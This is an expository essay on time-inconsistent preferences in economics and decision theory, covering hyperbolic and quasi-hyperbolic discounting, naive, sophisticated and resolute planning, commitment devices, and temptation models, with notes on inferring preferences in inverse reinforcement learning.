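# Time-inconsistent preferences and the problem of inferring what an agent really wants from its choices

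## What it means for preferences to conflict over time

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when the passage of time alone changes how it ranks the same outcomes. It makes a plan and later prefers to do something else, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists have studied such agents since the 1950s, largely to explain why people put off saving and unpleasant tasks, and why they pay for arrangements that limit their own later choices. Time inconsistency also makes it hard to infer what an agent wants from its choices, because choices made at different times suggest different preferences.

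Suppose an agent values a sum of money by multiplying it by 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of days it must wait. If offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, it takes the $100, because it values the two at 100 and 110/2 = 55. If offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, it prefers the $110, because it values the two at 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44. But after 30 days, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is still a day away, so the agent takes the $100. Its preference switches after day 21, when the sums are nine and ten days away and it values both at exactly 10. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use the same sums and credit a 1994 study for the observation that many people reverse their preferences in this way.

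The figures 100, 55, 3.44 and 3.23 come from a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers that the agent's choices maximise. Economists can't observe these numbers directly, so they infer the ranking from choices by assuming that an agent chooses what it prefers. They call this assumption revealed preference. Machine learning researchers face a similar task in value learning, where they try to have a machine learn what people want when nobody can specify it fully. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function, the field's name for a utility function, from a person's behaviour.

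Economists use the word "self" for an agent at one date, with the preferences it has at that date. The self of day 0 and the self of day 30 are the same agent at two different dates. The term does not imply that several persons share one body.

### How agents weigh delay

A discount function gives the weight w(d) that an agent puts on a reward d days away, with w(0) = 1. Most papers use one of three forms.

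Exponential discounting sets w(d) = δᵈ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Every extra day of waiting removes the same fraction of the value, whether that day is tomorrow or a year off. Exponential discounting has been the standard assumption in economics since Paul Samuelson's 1937 work.

Hyperbolic discounting sets w(d) = 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a less patient agent. In the opening example k = 1, so the first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the thirty-first takes off only about 3 per cent of what is left. Psychologists, notably George Ainslie, came to favour this shape after experiments on animals and then on people.

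Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential form for the future and adds one extra penalty, β, for anything that is not immediate. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, so that the agent at date t maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where uₜ is the utility it gets at date t itself. A β below 1 is present bias; at β = 1 the formula is exponential again. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to a single person at odds with their own future choices, and most behavioural economists have followed him.

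The table applies each function to the $100 due on day 30 and the $110 due on day 31. The quasi-hyperbolic function has β = ½ and δ = 1, the values Laibson (2018) used in a lecture to build intuition.

| Discount function | Worth on day 0 ($100 / $110) | Worth on day 30 ($100 / $110) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 21.5 / 22.4 | 100 / 104.5 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 3.23 / 3.44 | 100 / 55 |
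| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = ½, δ = 1 | 50 / 55 | 100 / 55 |

The exponential agent waits for the $110 on both dates. The other two plan to wait but later change their minds, at different times. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that a hyperbolic chooser can switch while the smaller reward is still some way off (day 21 here), whereas a quasi-hyperbolic one switches only when the reward is available immediately. Ainslie objects to the quasi-hyperbolic version, arguing in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that economists adopted it more to keep their mathematics tractable than to fit experience. Either function is enough to define the problem.

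### Why the weights must shrink at a constant rate

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) asked when an agent that is free to reconsider its plan will stick to it. He answered that if the weights depend only on delay, only an exponential function guarantees that the agent will. He worked in continuous time, but the reasoning is easy to follow in days.

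Suppose the agent compares a smaller reward due in d days with a larger one due in d + 1 days. It prefers to wait if the ratio w(d + 1)/w(d), the fraction of its value a reward keeps through the extra day, exceeds the smaller reward divided by the larger. Tomorrow the same rewards will be d − 1 and d days away, and the relevant ratio will be w(d)/w(d − 1). If the two ratios differ, some pair of rewards has a size ratio between them, and the agent will rank that pair one way today and the other way tomorrow. In the opening example, the agent waits for the $110 only if the ratio exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. The ratio is 31/32, or about 0.97, thirty days ahead but only ½ on the day, so the agent's preference reverses.

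To be safe against every such pair, the agent needs

w(1)/w(0) = w(2)/w(1) = w(3)/w(2) = …

If the common ratio is δ, then since w(0) = 1, we have w(1) = δ, w(2) = δ², and in general w(d) = δᵈ, which is the exponential function. Conversely, when a day passes, an exponential agent's weights on all the dates still ahead grow by the same factor, 1/δ, so no comparison between those dates changes. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the later decision confirms the earlier one.

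The condition that weights depend only on delay matters here. Strotz gives the case of a man looking forward to champagne next September 26. He may weigh that pleasure by how far off it is, or by the fact that September 26 is his birthday. Only the first weight can change as the day approaches, because it depends on the shrinking delay. Lattimore and Hutter generalize this in a theorem about an agent that may use a new list of weights at every age. The agent is time consistent exactly when each later list is the original list, for the dates still to come, multiplied by a single constant.

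Some agents whose discounting is far from exponential pass this test. An agent that counts every reward in full up to a fixed final date, and nothing afterwards, is consistent. One that counts everything within the next two steps, and nothing beyond, is not. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a prize that grows while the agent waits, from 1/2 now to 2/3 at the next step, and so on. Suppose the agent is naive, meaning that it plans as if its later selves will share its present ranking. At each step it sees a slightly larger prize one step ahead and plans to take that one instead, so it waits forever and collects nothing.

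### Behaviour that only looks inconsistent

People most often confuse time inconsistency with impatience. An exponential agent with a daily discount factor of δ = 0.9 takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $99 to it now. It also plans to take $100 on day 30 over $110 on day 31, and it does so when day 30 comes. This agent may end up poor, but it always follows its plans. Cheung concludes that a measure of plain impatience predicts near-sighted choices in general but does not specifically predict trouble with temptation or self-control.

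People also change their minds because their situation has changed. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* give the example of someone who has just eaten a salad and may want a burger today but a salad next week. By the slides' rule of thumb, such changes of taste should be random in direction, but in many experiments choices shift consistently one way.

The rule of thumb is weaker than it sounds, because new information can also push everyone in the same direction. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, imagine people who choose a snack a week ahead. There is a 20 per cent chance that they will feel gorged on the day and prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise they will prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. In advance they all choose the healthy snack, since its expected advantage (0.2 × 5 = 1) exceeds that of the unhealthy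 one (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A week later four people in five switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. All of them are time consistent, although an onlooker would attribute the switch to weak will. Their ranking of the snacks when gorged and their ranking when not gorged stayed the same throughout, and they switched because they learned which state they were in.

So abandoning a plan counts as time inconsistency only if the agent does so even though all its expectations about its future desires and means were correct. This is how Strotz originally framed the question.

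### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

There is a subtler confusion, between preferences that reverse when a choice moves into the future and preferences that reverse as the future arrives. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated them by defining three properties. They are easiest to see if one puts three questions to the agent:

- Today: $100 today or $110 tomorrow?
- Today: $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31?
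- On day 30: $100 that day or $110 on day 31?

Preferences are stationary if the two answers given today match, so pushing both rewards back by the same amount makes no difference. They are time invariant if the agent answers the question about "now and a day later" the same way on day 0 and on day 30, so only the delay from the moment of choice matters, not the calendar date. They are time consistent if the agent gives the same answer about days 30 and 31 whenever someone asks.

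Each property equates two of the three answers, so any two properties imply the third. Halevy proves this for arbitrary sums and dates. No single property implies another, as three agents show. The hyperbolic agent is time invariant, since it applies the same weights on every date, but it is neither stationary nor consistent. A tenant needs the $100 for rent due today, but at any other time she would wait a day for the extra $10. She is not stationary, because her two answers today differ, but she plans to wait on day 30 and does, so she is time consistent. An exponential discounter whose δ falls from 0.95 to 0.9 over the month is stationary on any given date but not time consistent, since it plans to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100.

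Most experiments ask only the first two questions, in one sitting, and researchers infer the answer to the third. This inference is valid only if preferences are time invariant, and Halevy found that many of his subjects' preferences were not. Strotz's theorem also assumes time invariance, because its weights depend only on delay and stay the same from date to date.

An agent can violate invariance even when her basic tastes stay the same. A philosophical blog post, *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes a drinker who likes wine occasionally but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She also knows she will have wine in nine days, so she wants none in ten. When the tenth day comes, she still wants none. Her later preferences agree with her earlier ones, yet she violates both stationarity and invariance. The post attributes this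 to Halevy's definition of invariance, which compares rewards at two dates without regard to what comes before and after them. The objection is a good one for wine, but it has less force for the isolated sums of money that Halevy's subjects ranked.

### Many rankings and no single one

The agent in the opening example has coherent preferences at every moment. Halevy assigns each date its own ranking of dated payments and requires that ranking to be complete, meaning it compares any two payments, and transitive, meaning that if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C. The agent's rankings on day 0 and day 30 both meet these requirements, so each can be represented by a utility function. The day-0 function assigns 3.44 to the $110 and 3.23 to the $100, while the day-30 function assigns 55 to the $110 and 100 to the $100. The phrase "the agent's utility function" is therefore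 misleading, because the agent has a function for each date and these functions rank the payments differently.

The same goes for "the best plan". *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes a "plethora of temporary optimal policies", each best from one point in time but not from later ones. Skalse and Abate (2025) discuss the same problem in machine learning in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Most work in their field assumes that the observed person discounts exponentially. Without that assumption, they note, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better for the person than another.

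Revealed preference does not help to choose among the functions. An observer who watches the agent sign up for the $110 on day 0 concludes that it prefers the $110, while one who watches it take the $100 on day 30 concludes that it prefers the $100, and both have applied the method correctly. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should determine what is good for them, has no meaning for choices of this kind.

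The selves all value $100 at 100 on the day it arrives, and they differ only in how much weight they put on waiting. Without those weights, the $110 is better on every date. But the agent never acts on that ranking once the $100 is less than nine days away. Anyone who adopts it has decided, on grounds other than the agent's choices, that the wait should not count.

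## How an agent plans when its preferences will change

Knowing how an agent ranks its options at each date is not enough to predict what it will do. Its choice today also depends on what it expects to choose later, and two agents with identical preferences can have different expectations. One may assume it will stick to the plan it makes now, while the other knows it won't.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership. At the start, an agent can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a membership, for a reward of −1. If it buys the membership, it can then either go home or exercise, which gives a reward of −16, followed by a reward of 30 one step later. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

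| Path through the tree | Worth at the start | Worth after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the full plan is the best of the three paths. Once the agent has bought the membership, it would rather go home, because the effort of exercising is now immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still a step away and is discounted.

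The outcome depends on how the agent plans. A naive agent buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home. By its initial preferences, this is the worst path in the table. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices. It sees that it would pay 1 and then go home, so it never buys. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when its later preferences oppose it, so it buys and exercises.

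To define the three planners exactly, let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards that a plan yields now, one step from now, two steps from now, and so on. Then value the plan as if the agent had begun counting delay n steps ago:

Vₙ = w(n)r₀ + w(n + 1)r₁ + w(n + 2)r₂ + …

- A resolute agent that made its plan t steps ago follows the plan with the highest Vₜ.
- A naive agent finds the plan with the highest V₀, takes the first action in it, and repeats the whole exercise at the next step.
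- A sophisticated agent also uses V₀, but it compares only the actions open to it now, each followed by what it will actually do afterwards.

For example, after buying, the resolute agent values exercise at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and going home at 0. Under exponential discounting, every n gives the same ranking of plans, and Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions then lead to the same behaviour, so economists who assume exponential discounting never have to say which planner they mean.

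A resolute agent must also remember its plan, which the other two planners don't need to do. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 one step later. If it plans at that moment, it takes the 2, because the delayed 3 is worth only 3/2, or 1.5. If it planned two steps earlier, it waits, because at that time the 2 was worth 2/3 and the 3 was worth 3/4. A resolute agent may therefore act differently in the same situation, depending on when it formed its plan.

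### A game between selves

A sophisticated agent's best action now depends on later actions that it will choose in the same way, so the definition looks circular. The usual solution is to treat each self as a player who controls a single move, and to solve the game backward from the last move. In the gym example, the last self to face a choice goes home. The first self takes that as given and compares 0 for going home with −1 for buying. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, identifies the result as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that every self does the best it can given what the later selves would do, including at points the agent never reaches.

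Naive and sophisticated planning can differ in a computer program by a single number, the delay an agent applies when it simulates its own later choices. The naive agent keeps counting that delay from the present, while the sophisticated agent resets it to zero, because the delay will be zero when the choice arrives. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses such programs to infer preferences from behaviour. In its example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and eats there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the longer route did not exist, she would go straight to another donut shop nearer her starting point, unless she liked the café enough to predict, correctly, that she could walk past the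 shop on the short route.

Working backwards can give more than one answer, for example when a later self is indifferent between its options. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can take a reward of ½ now or move on to a second choice, between 1 at once and 2 a step later. At the second choice, it values both options at 1. But the first self values the 1 at ½ and the 2 at 2/3, so it cares which one the later self picks. If it expects the later self to wait for the 2, it should move on. If it expects the later self to take the 1, it may as well take the ½ now. Both patterns of behaviour are sophisticated, and the agent's preferences don't favour either.

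Another reason is the lack of a deadline. Suppose an agent would put off a chore for one day but not for two. With a deadline, it can count back from the last day: it will do the chore then, so it would not do it the day before, so it would do it the day before that, and so on. Sarver remarks that this alternating pattern seems strange and possibly unrealistic, since one extra day before the deadline changes whether the agent acts on the first day or the second. Without a deadline, the agent has no last day to count back from, and acting on odd days and acting on even days are both solutions. If each day it expected to follow the solution in which it acts tomorrow, it would delay forever despite predicting its preferences perfectly. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that an agent's belief about what it will do on a given date stays the same from day to day.

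Sometimes an agent has no predictable plan that it would stick to. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can take a small treat worth 1 and almost certainly face the same choice again, or set out on a long path to a prize worth 100. If it expects to take treats forever, setting out now is better (3.3 versus 3.0). If it expects to set out next time, taking one more treat first is better (about 4.1 versus 3.3). Under any predictable plan, the agent will have a reason to deviate at some point, so a sophisticated agent can only choose at random.

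### When foresight helps and when it harms

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses two examples with the same four numbers to show that an agent that understands its own weakness does not always do better than one unaware of it.

In the first, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the losses matter to her choice. Her discounting is quasi-hyperbolic with β = ½ and δ = 1, so she counts any future loss at half its size.

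A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday, when she gives up the least. A naive person compares 3 today with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and waits. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with 4 and waits again, and on the third she compares 8 with 6.5 and waits once more. She writes it on the fourth Saturday and misses the best film. A sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off until the fourth, so on the second she would compare 5 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and write it then. Knowing this, she sees the first film, because the loss from writing next week is worth only 2.5 to her today, compared with 3 for writing now.

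In the second example, the person has a coupon for one film and must choose which Saturday to use it. This time the pleasure is immediate. A time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13. A naive person plans to do the same, but on the third Saturday she sees the film worth 8, because she values the later film at only half of 13, or 6.5. A sophisticated person foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday she would therefore compare a film worth 5 with half of 8, and go then. She foresees this too, so on the first Saturday she compares a film worth 3 with half of 5, and uses her coupon on the worst film of the month.

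| Planner | Saturday on which she writes the report | Saturday on which she sees the film |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistent | 1 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 1 |
| Naive | 4 | 3 |

In both cases the sophisticated person acts sooner than the naive one, because she is less hopeful about what will happen if she waits. Acting sooner helps her when she is tempted to delay, but hurts her when she is tempted to take a reward too early. The harm doesn't depend on which self's preferences we use. Even on the first Saturday, when the sophisticated film-goer chooses the film worth 3, she would prefer to see the film worth 8 two weeks later, which is worth 4 to her that day. She chooses the earlier film only because she can't rely on her next self to wait.

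Small biases can add up to large losses in the same way. Suppose β is 0.9 and the effort a chore takes rises by 10 per cent a week. A naive person delays every week, since 0.9 × 1.1 is just under 1, and after 25 weeks the chore takes almost eleven times as much effort. A sophisticated person would do the chore before the effort rose by more than about 11 per cent. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when rewards are immediate, it is instead the sophisticated person who can lose a great deal from even a slight present bias.

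Foresight can also produce behaviour that looks like the opposite of present bias. Suppose a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sports she would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13. A time-consistent student writes on Saturday. A sophisticated student with β = ½ knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes on Friday, a day earlier than the time-consistent student. The rule that sophisticated people act sooner than naive ones holds only for a single task. Suppose a person may see two of three films, worth 6, 11 and 21, at most one each week. The naive person sees the first two. The sophisticated person skips the first because she knows that if she saw it, she would use her one remaining visit on the second film and miss the third. So the timing of a choice alone doesn't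 show whether an agent foresaw its later preferences.

### Partial naivety

Most people probably fall between the two extremes, knowing that they will be tempted but underestimating how much. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) defines this formally. A partially naive agent has a present bias of β but believes that its later selves will have a milder bias, β̂, between β and 1. It predicts that from tomorrow on it will act as a sophisticated agent with bias β̂ would, and picks its best action today given that prediction. The agent is sophisticated if β̂ = β and naive if β̂ = 1.

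Behaviour does not change smoothly between these extremes. Sarver works through the report example for every value of β̂, keeping β at ½. If β̂ is 0.625 or more, the person writes on the last Saturday, like a fully naive person. If it is below about 0.615, she writes on the second, like a sophisticated one. Between these values, she writes on the first, as a time-consistent person would. At β̂ = 0.62, for example, she believes that she would write on the third Saturday (8 is less than 0.62 × 13, or 8.06) but not on the second (5 is more than 0.62 × 8, or 4.96). She therefore wrongly expects that waiting today would mean a cost of 8 in two weeks, which is equivalent to 4 for her now, so she writes today at a cost of 3.

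For any given task, an agent that is close enough to sophisticated behaves exactly as a sophisticated one would. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that for any gap between β̂ and β, however small, there is some task the agent will put off forever. This happens whenever the agent prefers doing the task tomorrow to doing it today, but believes that tomorrow it will no longer want to wait. For example, an agent with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6 will forever put off a task whose cost rises by 80 per cent each period. It waits because 0.5 × 1.8 is less than 1, and it expects to act next period because 0.6 × 1.8 is more than 1.

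They also found that adding a better option can leave an agent worse off. An agent chooses a task mainly for its long-run benefit, but whether the agent starts it depends on how the immediate effort compares with the loss from a short delay. Someone who would sign up at once for a pension plan with a single investment fund may never sign up for one with many, because she always intends to work out the best choice soon.

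Such a person should eventually notice that she never follows through. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people learn somewhat but doubt that they learn quickly, because people can know that they are generally too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. Their theorems about endless delay depend on learning being slow. If people learn quickly from each failure, severe procrastination should be temporary.

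### Tricks, rules and resolutions

A sophisticated agent can influence its later selves through commitment, a step taken now that removes or penalises an option it would otherwise expect to choose later. The economist Thomas Schelling described everyday examples in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978), such as putting the alarm clock across the room so that one has to get up to turn it off, or asking a friend to police one's smoking. Schelling treated these as strategic moves like those one might make against another person. They change the later self's options or payoffs, so they fit easily into the game between selves. A gym-goer who handed a friend a deposit worth 2, to be forfeited if she skipped, would exercise, because going home would then be worth −2 and exercising −1.

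But people also resist temptation with no clock or friend to help them. Ainslie complains in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that economists' models cannot explain this, because in those models an agent who re-examines a resolution while tempted always abandons it. His explanation, set out at length in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), is that people follow personal rules and treat today's choice as a precedent. If someone with such a rule skips the gym today, she expects to skip it next week as well, so she stands to lose much more than one session.

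Hyperbolic discounting makes this work. After buying, a single session at the gym is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. A session seven days later is worth −16/8 + 30/9 ≈ 1.33 to it today. If the agent believes it will go to both sessions or neither, exercising is worth about 0.33 and going home is worth 0, so it exercises. Only its beliefs about its options have changed, since its preferences are the same and it has made no binding commitment.

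The agent's rule holds only as long as it believes that an exception today would make later exceptions likely. Its best option would be to skip today and exercise next week, which is worth 1.33, and it will think the same next week. That is why people look for excuses that won't count as precedents, such as a birthday or a holiday, and why a rule with a clear boundary, such as never drinking, can be easier to keep than a rule to drink moderately. O'Donoghue and Rabin raise a related difficulty. A person can learn about her future self from her own past restraint only if she is unsure how strong her present bias is. A sophisticated agent in their sense knows this exactly, so it would learn nothing new from a lapse. Personal rules therefore need an agent that is uncertain about itself, which describes most people but none of the three planners defined above.

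The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can be resolute. His argument is practical, because resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones and don't need commitment devices. The film example supports him. The sophisticated person sees a film worth 3 on the first Saturday because she doesn't trust her later selves to wait. If she could resolve to wait, she would see the one worth 13. Every self would prefer that, since her first self values the later film at 6.5 rather than 3, and each later self would get something instead of nothing.

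On the third Saturday, the agent can have 8 now or something it values at 6.5, and nothing prevents it from taking the 8. Its earlier selves have already waited, and it keeps what it gained from them whatever it chooses. It is unclear why it should act against its own preference to follow a plan. McClennen rejects the assumption that a rational agent should judge each choice only by what lies ahead. In his view, the agent has a reason to carry out the plan because it adopted the plan and got this far by following it.

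Critics reply with a dilemma. If the agent still prefers the 8 on the third Saturday, McClennen is asking it to choose what it likes less. If adopting the plan has changed its preference, its preferences no longer conflict and it doesn't need to be resolute. The second half of the dilemma seems less damaging, since an agent that can bring its later preferences into line by making a plan has a useful ability, whether or not that counts as resoluteness. The first half is harder to answer. In the gym example, the self that has to exercise gets −1 from the resolute plan, but would have had 0 if the agent had never bought the membership. It doesn't share in the gains from cooperation, which go only to the self that made the plan and the self that enjoys the benefit. To justify exercising, one would have to argue that those two selves have authority over the one in between.

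## Attempts to describe such an agent with one utility function

Describing the gym-goer who buys a membership and then goes home seems to require two utility functions, one for each date. Several economists have tried to describe people like her with a single fixed function by changing another part of the description, such as what the function ranks or how accurately the agent sees its options.

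### Ranking menus instead of meals

Suppose a woman prefers a salad to a burger in the morning but knows that she will crave the burger at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain her behaviour without assuming that her preferences change. In their model she ranks menus, the sets of dishes she could later choose from. A burger on the menu can make her worse off even if she never eats it, because resisting it takes effort.

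Each dish has two numbers. Its commitment utility, u, is its value to her when it is the only dish available. Its temptation utility, v, measures how strongly she craves it at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum runs over all the dishes on the menu. She eats the dish x with the highest u + v. If y is the most tempting dish, eating x costs her v(y) − v(x) in self-control. Let the salad have u = 3 and v = 0, and the burger u = 1 and v = 1.5.

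| Menu | What she eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 0 | 3 |
| Salad and burger | Salad, since 3 + 0 exceeds 1 + 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Burger only | Burger | 0 | 1 |

She would give up to 1.5 units of utility to eat at a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would have the salad either way. A sophisticated agent with changing preferences would never do this, because it gains nothing by removing an option it would turn down anyway. If the burger's v rose to 2.5, she would eat it, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 1, the same as the burger alone.

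The model rests on the usual assumptions of expected utility theory and one new axiom, Set Betweenness. If an agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the axiom requires her to rank the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. Someone who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best dish, so she values the combined menu exactly as much as A. Under the axiom, a dish the agent doesn't eat can never raise a menu's value, and it can lower the value only if it is the most tempting dish on the menu.

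Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the formula describes a person's choices between menus exactly when those choices satisfy these axioms. Outside some special cases, the choices also determine u and v up to a change of scale. An observer can find u from the one-dish menus, and can measure v by replacing the burger with a slice of cake. If the two-dish menu rises in value from 1.5 to 2 and she still eats the salad, the cake is half a unit less tempting than the burger.

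Using this to separate what she wants from what she craves requires observing her choices between menus. An observer who sees only her choice at lunch learns that u + v is higher for the salad, but not how the total divides into u and v. She must also foresee her temptation, because a naive person sees no reason to limit her options and would choose the same menu as someone who is never tempted. Temptation may also start before she chooses a menu, as when someone booking a table already craves tomorrow's burger and the craving affects her choice of restaurant. *Commitment and Self-Control* modifies the model so that future consumption can tempt people as well, and finds that they may then have no demand for commitment.

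Set Betweenness is open to doubt. In the model, adding the cake, with a v of 1, to the menu of salad and burger leaves the menu's value at 1.5, because the cake adds nothing to the effort of resisting the burger. But if the efforts of resisting the two add up, the menu is worth only 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. That is less than a menu of the salad and either temptation alone, which violates the axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cases and exclude them to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that excluding them makes the axiom too restrictive as an account of temptation.

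### A planner and a doer

In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed dividing the agent into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted this among Thaler's main contributions when it awarded him the Nobel prize in economics. The planner and the doer coexist at every moment, unlike the selves discussed so far, which exist at different times.

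Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turn a similar idea into a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each period. Each period has two moves. First the long-run self decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but lowers utility for both. Then the short-run self does whatever it likes best. Since the long-run self can predict this response, it effectively picks the action and pays for it. The game therefore reduces to a single problem, which is to maximise the discounted sum of

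u(a) − C(a),

where u(a) is the utility of action a in the current period and C(a) is the cost of getting the short-run self to take it. In the simplest version, this cost is a constant, λ, times the immediate utility forgone by not taking the most tempting action. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* point out that this gives a model of Gul and Pesendorfer's type.

The two selves agree about the value of each period's outcomes, and that value stays fixed. They disagree only about the future, which the long-run self discounts at a constant rate and the short-run self ignores. The cost of self-control varies with what else is available and how busy the person's mind is. Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments in which people gave in to temptation more often when they had to keep something else in mind, and take this as a reason to think that the cost rises more than proportionally as control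 gets harder.

A cost of that kind can make choices look erratic. Suppose the cost is the square of the immediate pleasure forgone. A salad is worth 5 to a person's long-run self and gives no immediate pleasure, a sandwich is worth 3 and gives 1 unit of pleasure, and a cake is worth 0 and gives 2. With only the salad and sandwich on offer, the salad is worth 5 − 1² = 4 after the cost of control, so she chooses it over the sandwich, which is worth 3. Adding the cake reduces the salad to 5 − 2² = 1 and the sandwich to 3 − 1² = 2, so she switches to the sandwich. Her long-run values haven't changed, but no fixed ranking of the three dishes fits her choices.

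The predictions also depend on where one period ends and the next begins. If a period lasts a day, tonight's cake tempts the short-run self at breakfast, but if it lasts an hour, it doesn't. In *Timing and Self‐Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) concede that the standard version is too sensitive to timing, and show that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the future. The repair seems sensible, but an observer then also has to estimate how short-sighted the short-run self is.

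### Mistakes about the future

People may also neglect the future because they can't predict it well. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2018) describes an agent that doesn't mind waiting but has to guess how good or bad future events will be. Its guesses are less accurate for more distant events, and this alone makes it act as if it discounted hyperbolically.

Suppose the utility of events of a certain kind averages 0 and varies from one event to another with variance V. The agent imagines an event t days away and forms an impression of its utility. The impression is right on average, but it contains random noise with variance Nt, which grows in proportion to the delay. The agent should therefore rely on only a fraction D of its impression. Its expected squared error is then

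(1 − D)²V + D²Nt.

The first term comes from real differences between events that the agent ignores, and the second from noise that it lets in. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(t) = V/(V + Nt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = N/V.

This is the hyperbolic discount function, with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson assume that both the utilities and the noise follow a normal distribution, in which case no other rule gives better estimates. If N equals V and utility is proportional to money, the agent values $110 a day away at 55 on average, like the agent in the opening example.

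When the average isn't 0, the agent shades its estimates towards it. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving would lower her utility by 2, and hitting the pothole would lower it by 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1 and a variance of 1, and from this distance the noise in her impression has a variance of 9. She gives her impression a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so on average she expects a loss of 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 and drives on. By the time she sees how deep the hole is, she can't avoid it.

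The driver regrets her choice, but she isn't time inconsistent, because she learned something on the way. On this theory, preferences never conflicted, so a single utility function is enough. The theory also implies that people should not want commitment, since their later selves will be better informed and should be free to act on what they know. It therefore can't explain why anyone pays to restrict their own choices.

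Gabaix and Laibson's account explains why patience varies so much with the task. They cite a 2015 study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task. The same monkeys discounted very little in a task that had the same timing but resembled foraging. If they had a fixed preference for early rewards, they should have discounted at a similar rate in both tasks.

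Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, removed the delay to test whether mistakes could produce hyperbolic choices. They asked people to value $50 that would shrink by 4 per cent 12 times and then be paid out immediately, rather than $50 paid in 12 months. The correct answer is about $30.64. People marked the money down too much when it shrank only once or twice and too little when it shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to their answers gave a β of 0.85, which economists would normally read as present bias, even though the task involved no waiting.

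In the ordinary questions about delay, people were more hyperbolic if they were unsure of their answers or answered the same question differently the second time. They became more hyperbolic when the experimenters described the payments in a more complicated way. Enke and colleagues estimate that mistakes account for 85 per cent of the fall in impatience as delays get longer. Their results support explanations based on error in general, rather than noisy forecasts in particular, because the task without delay involved no forecasting.

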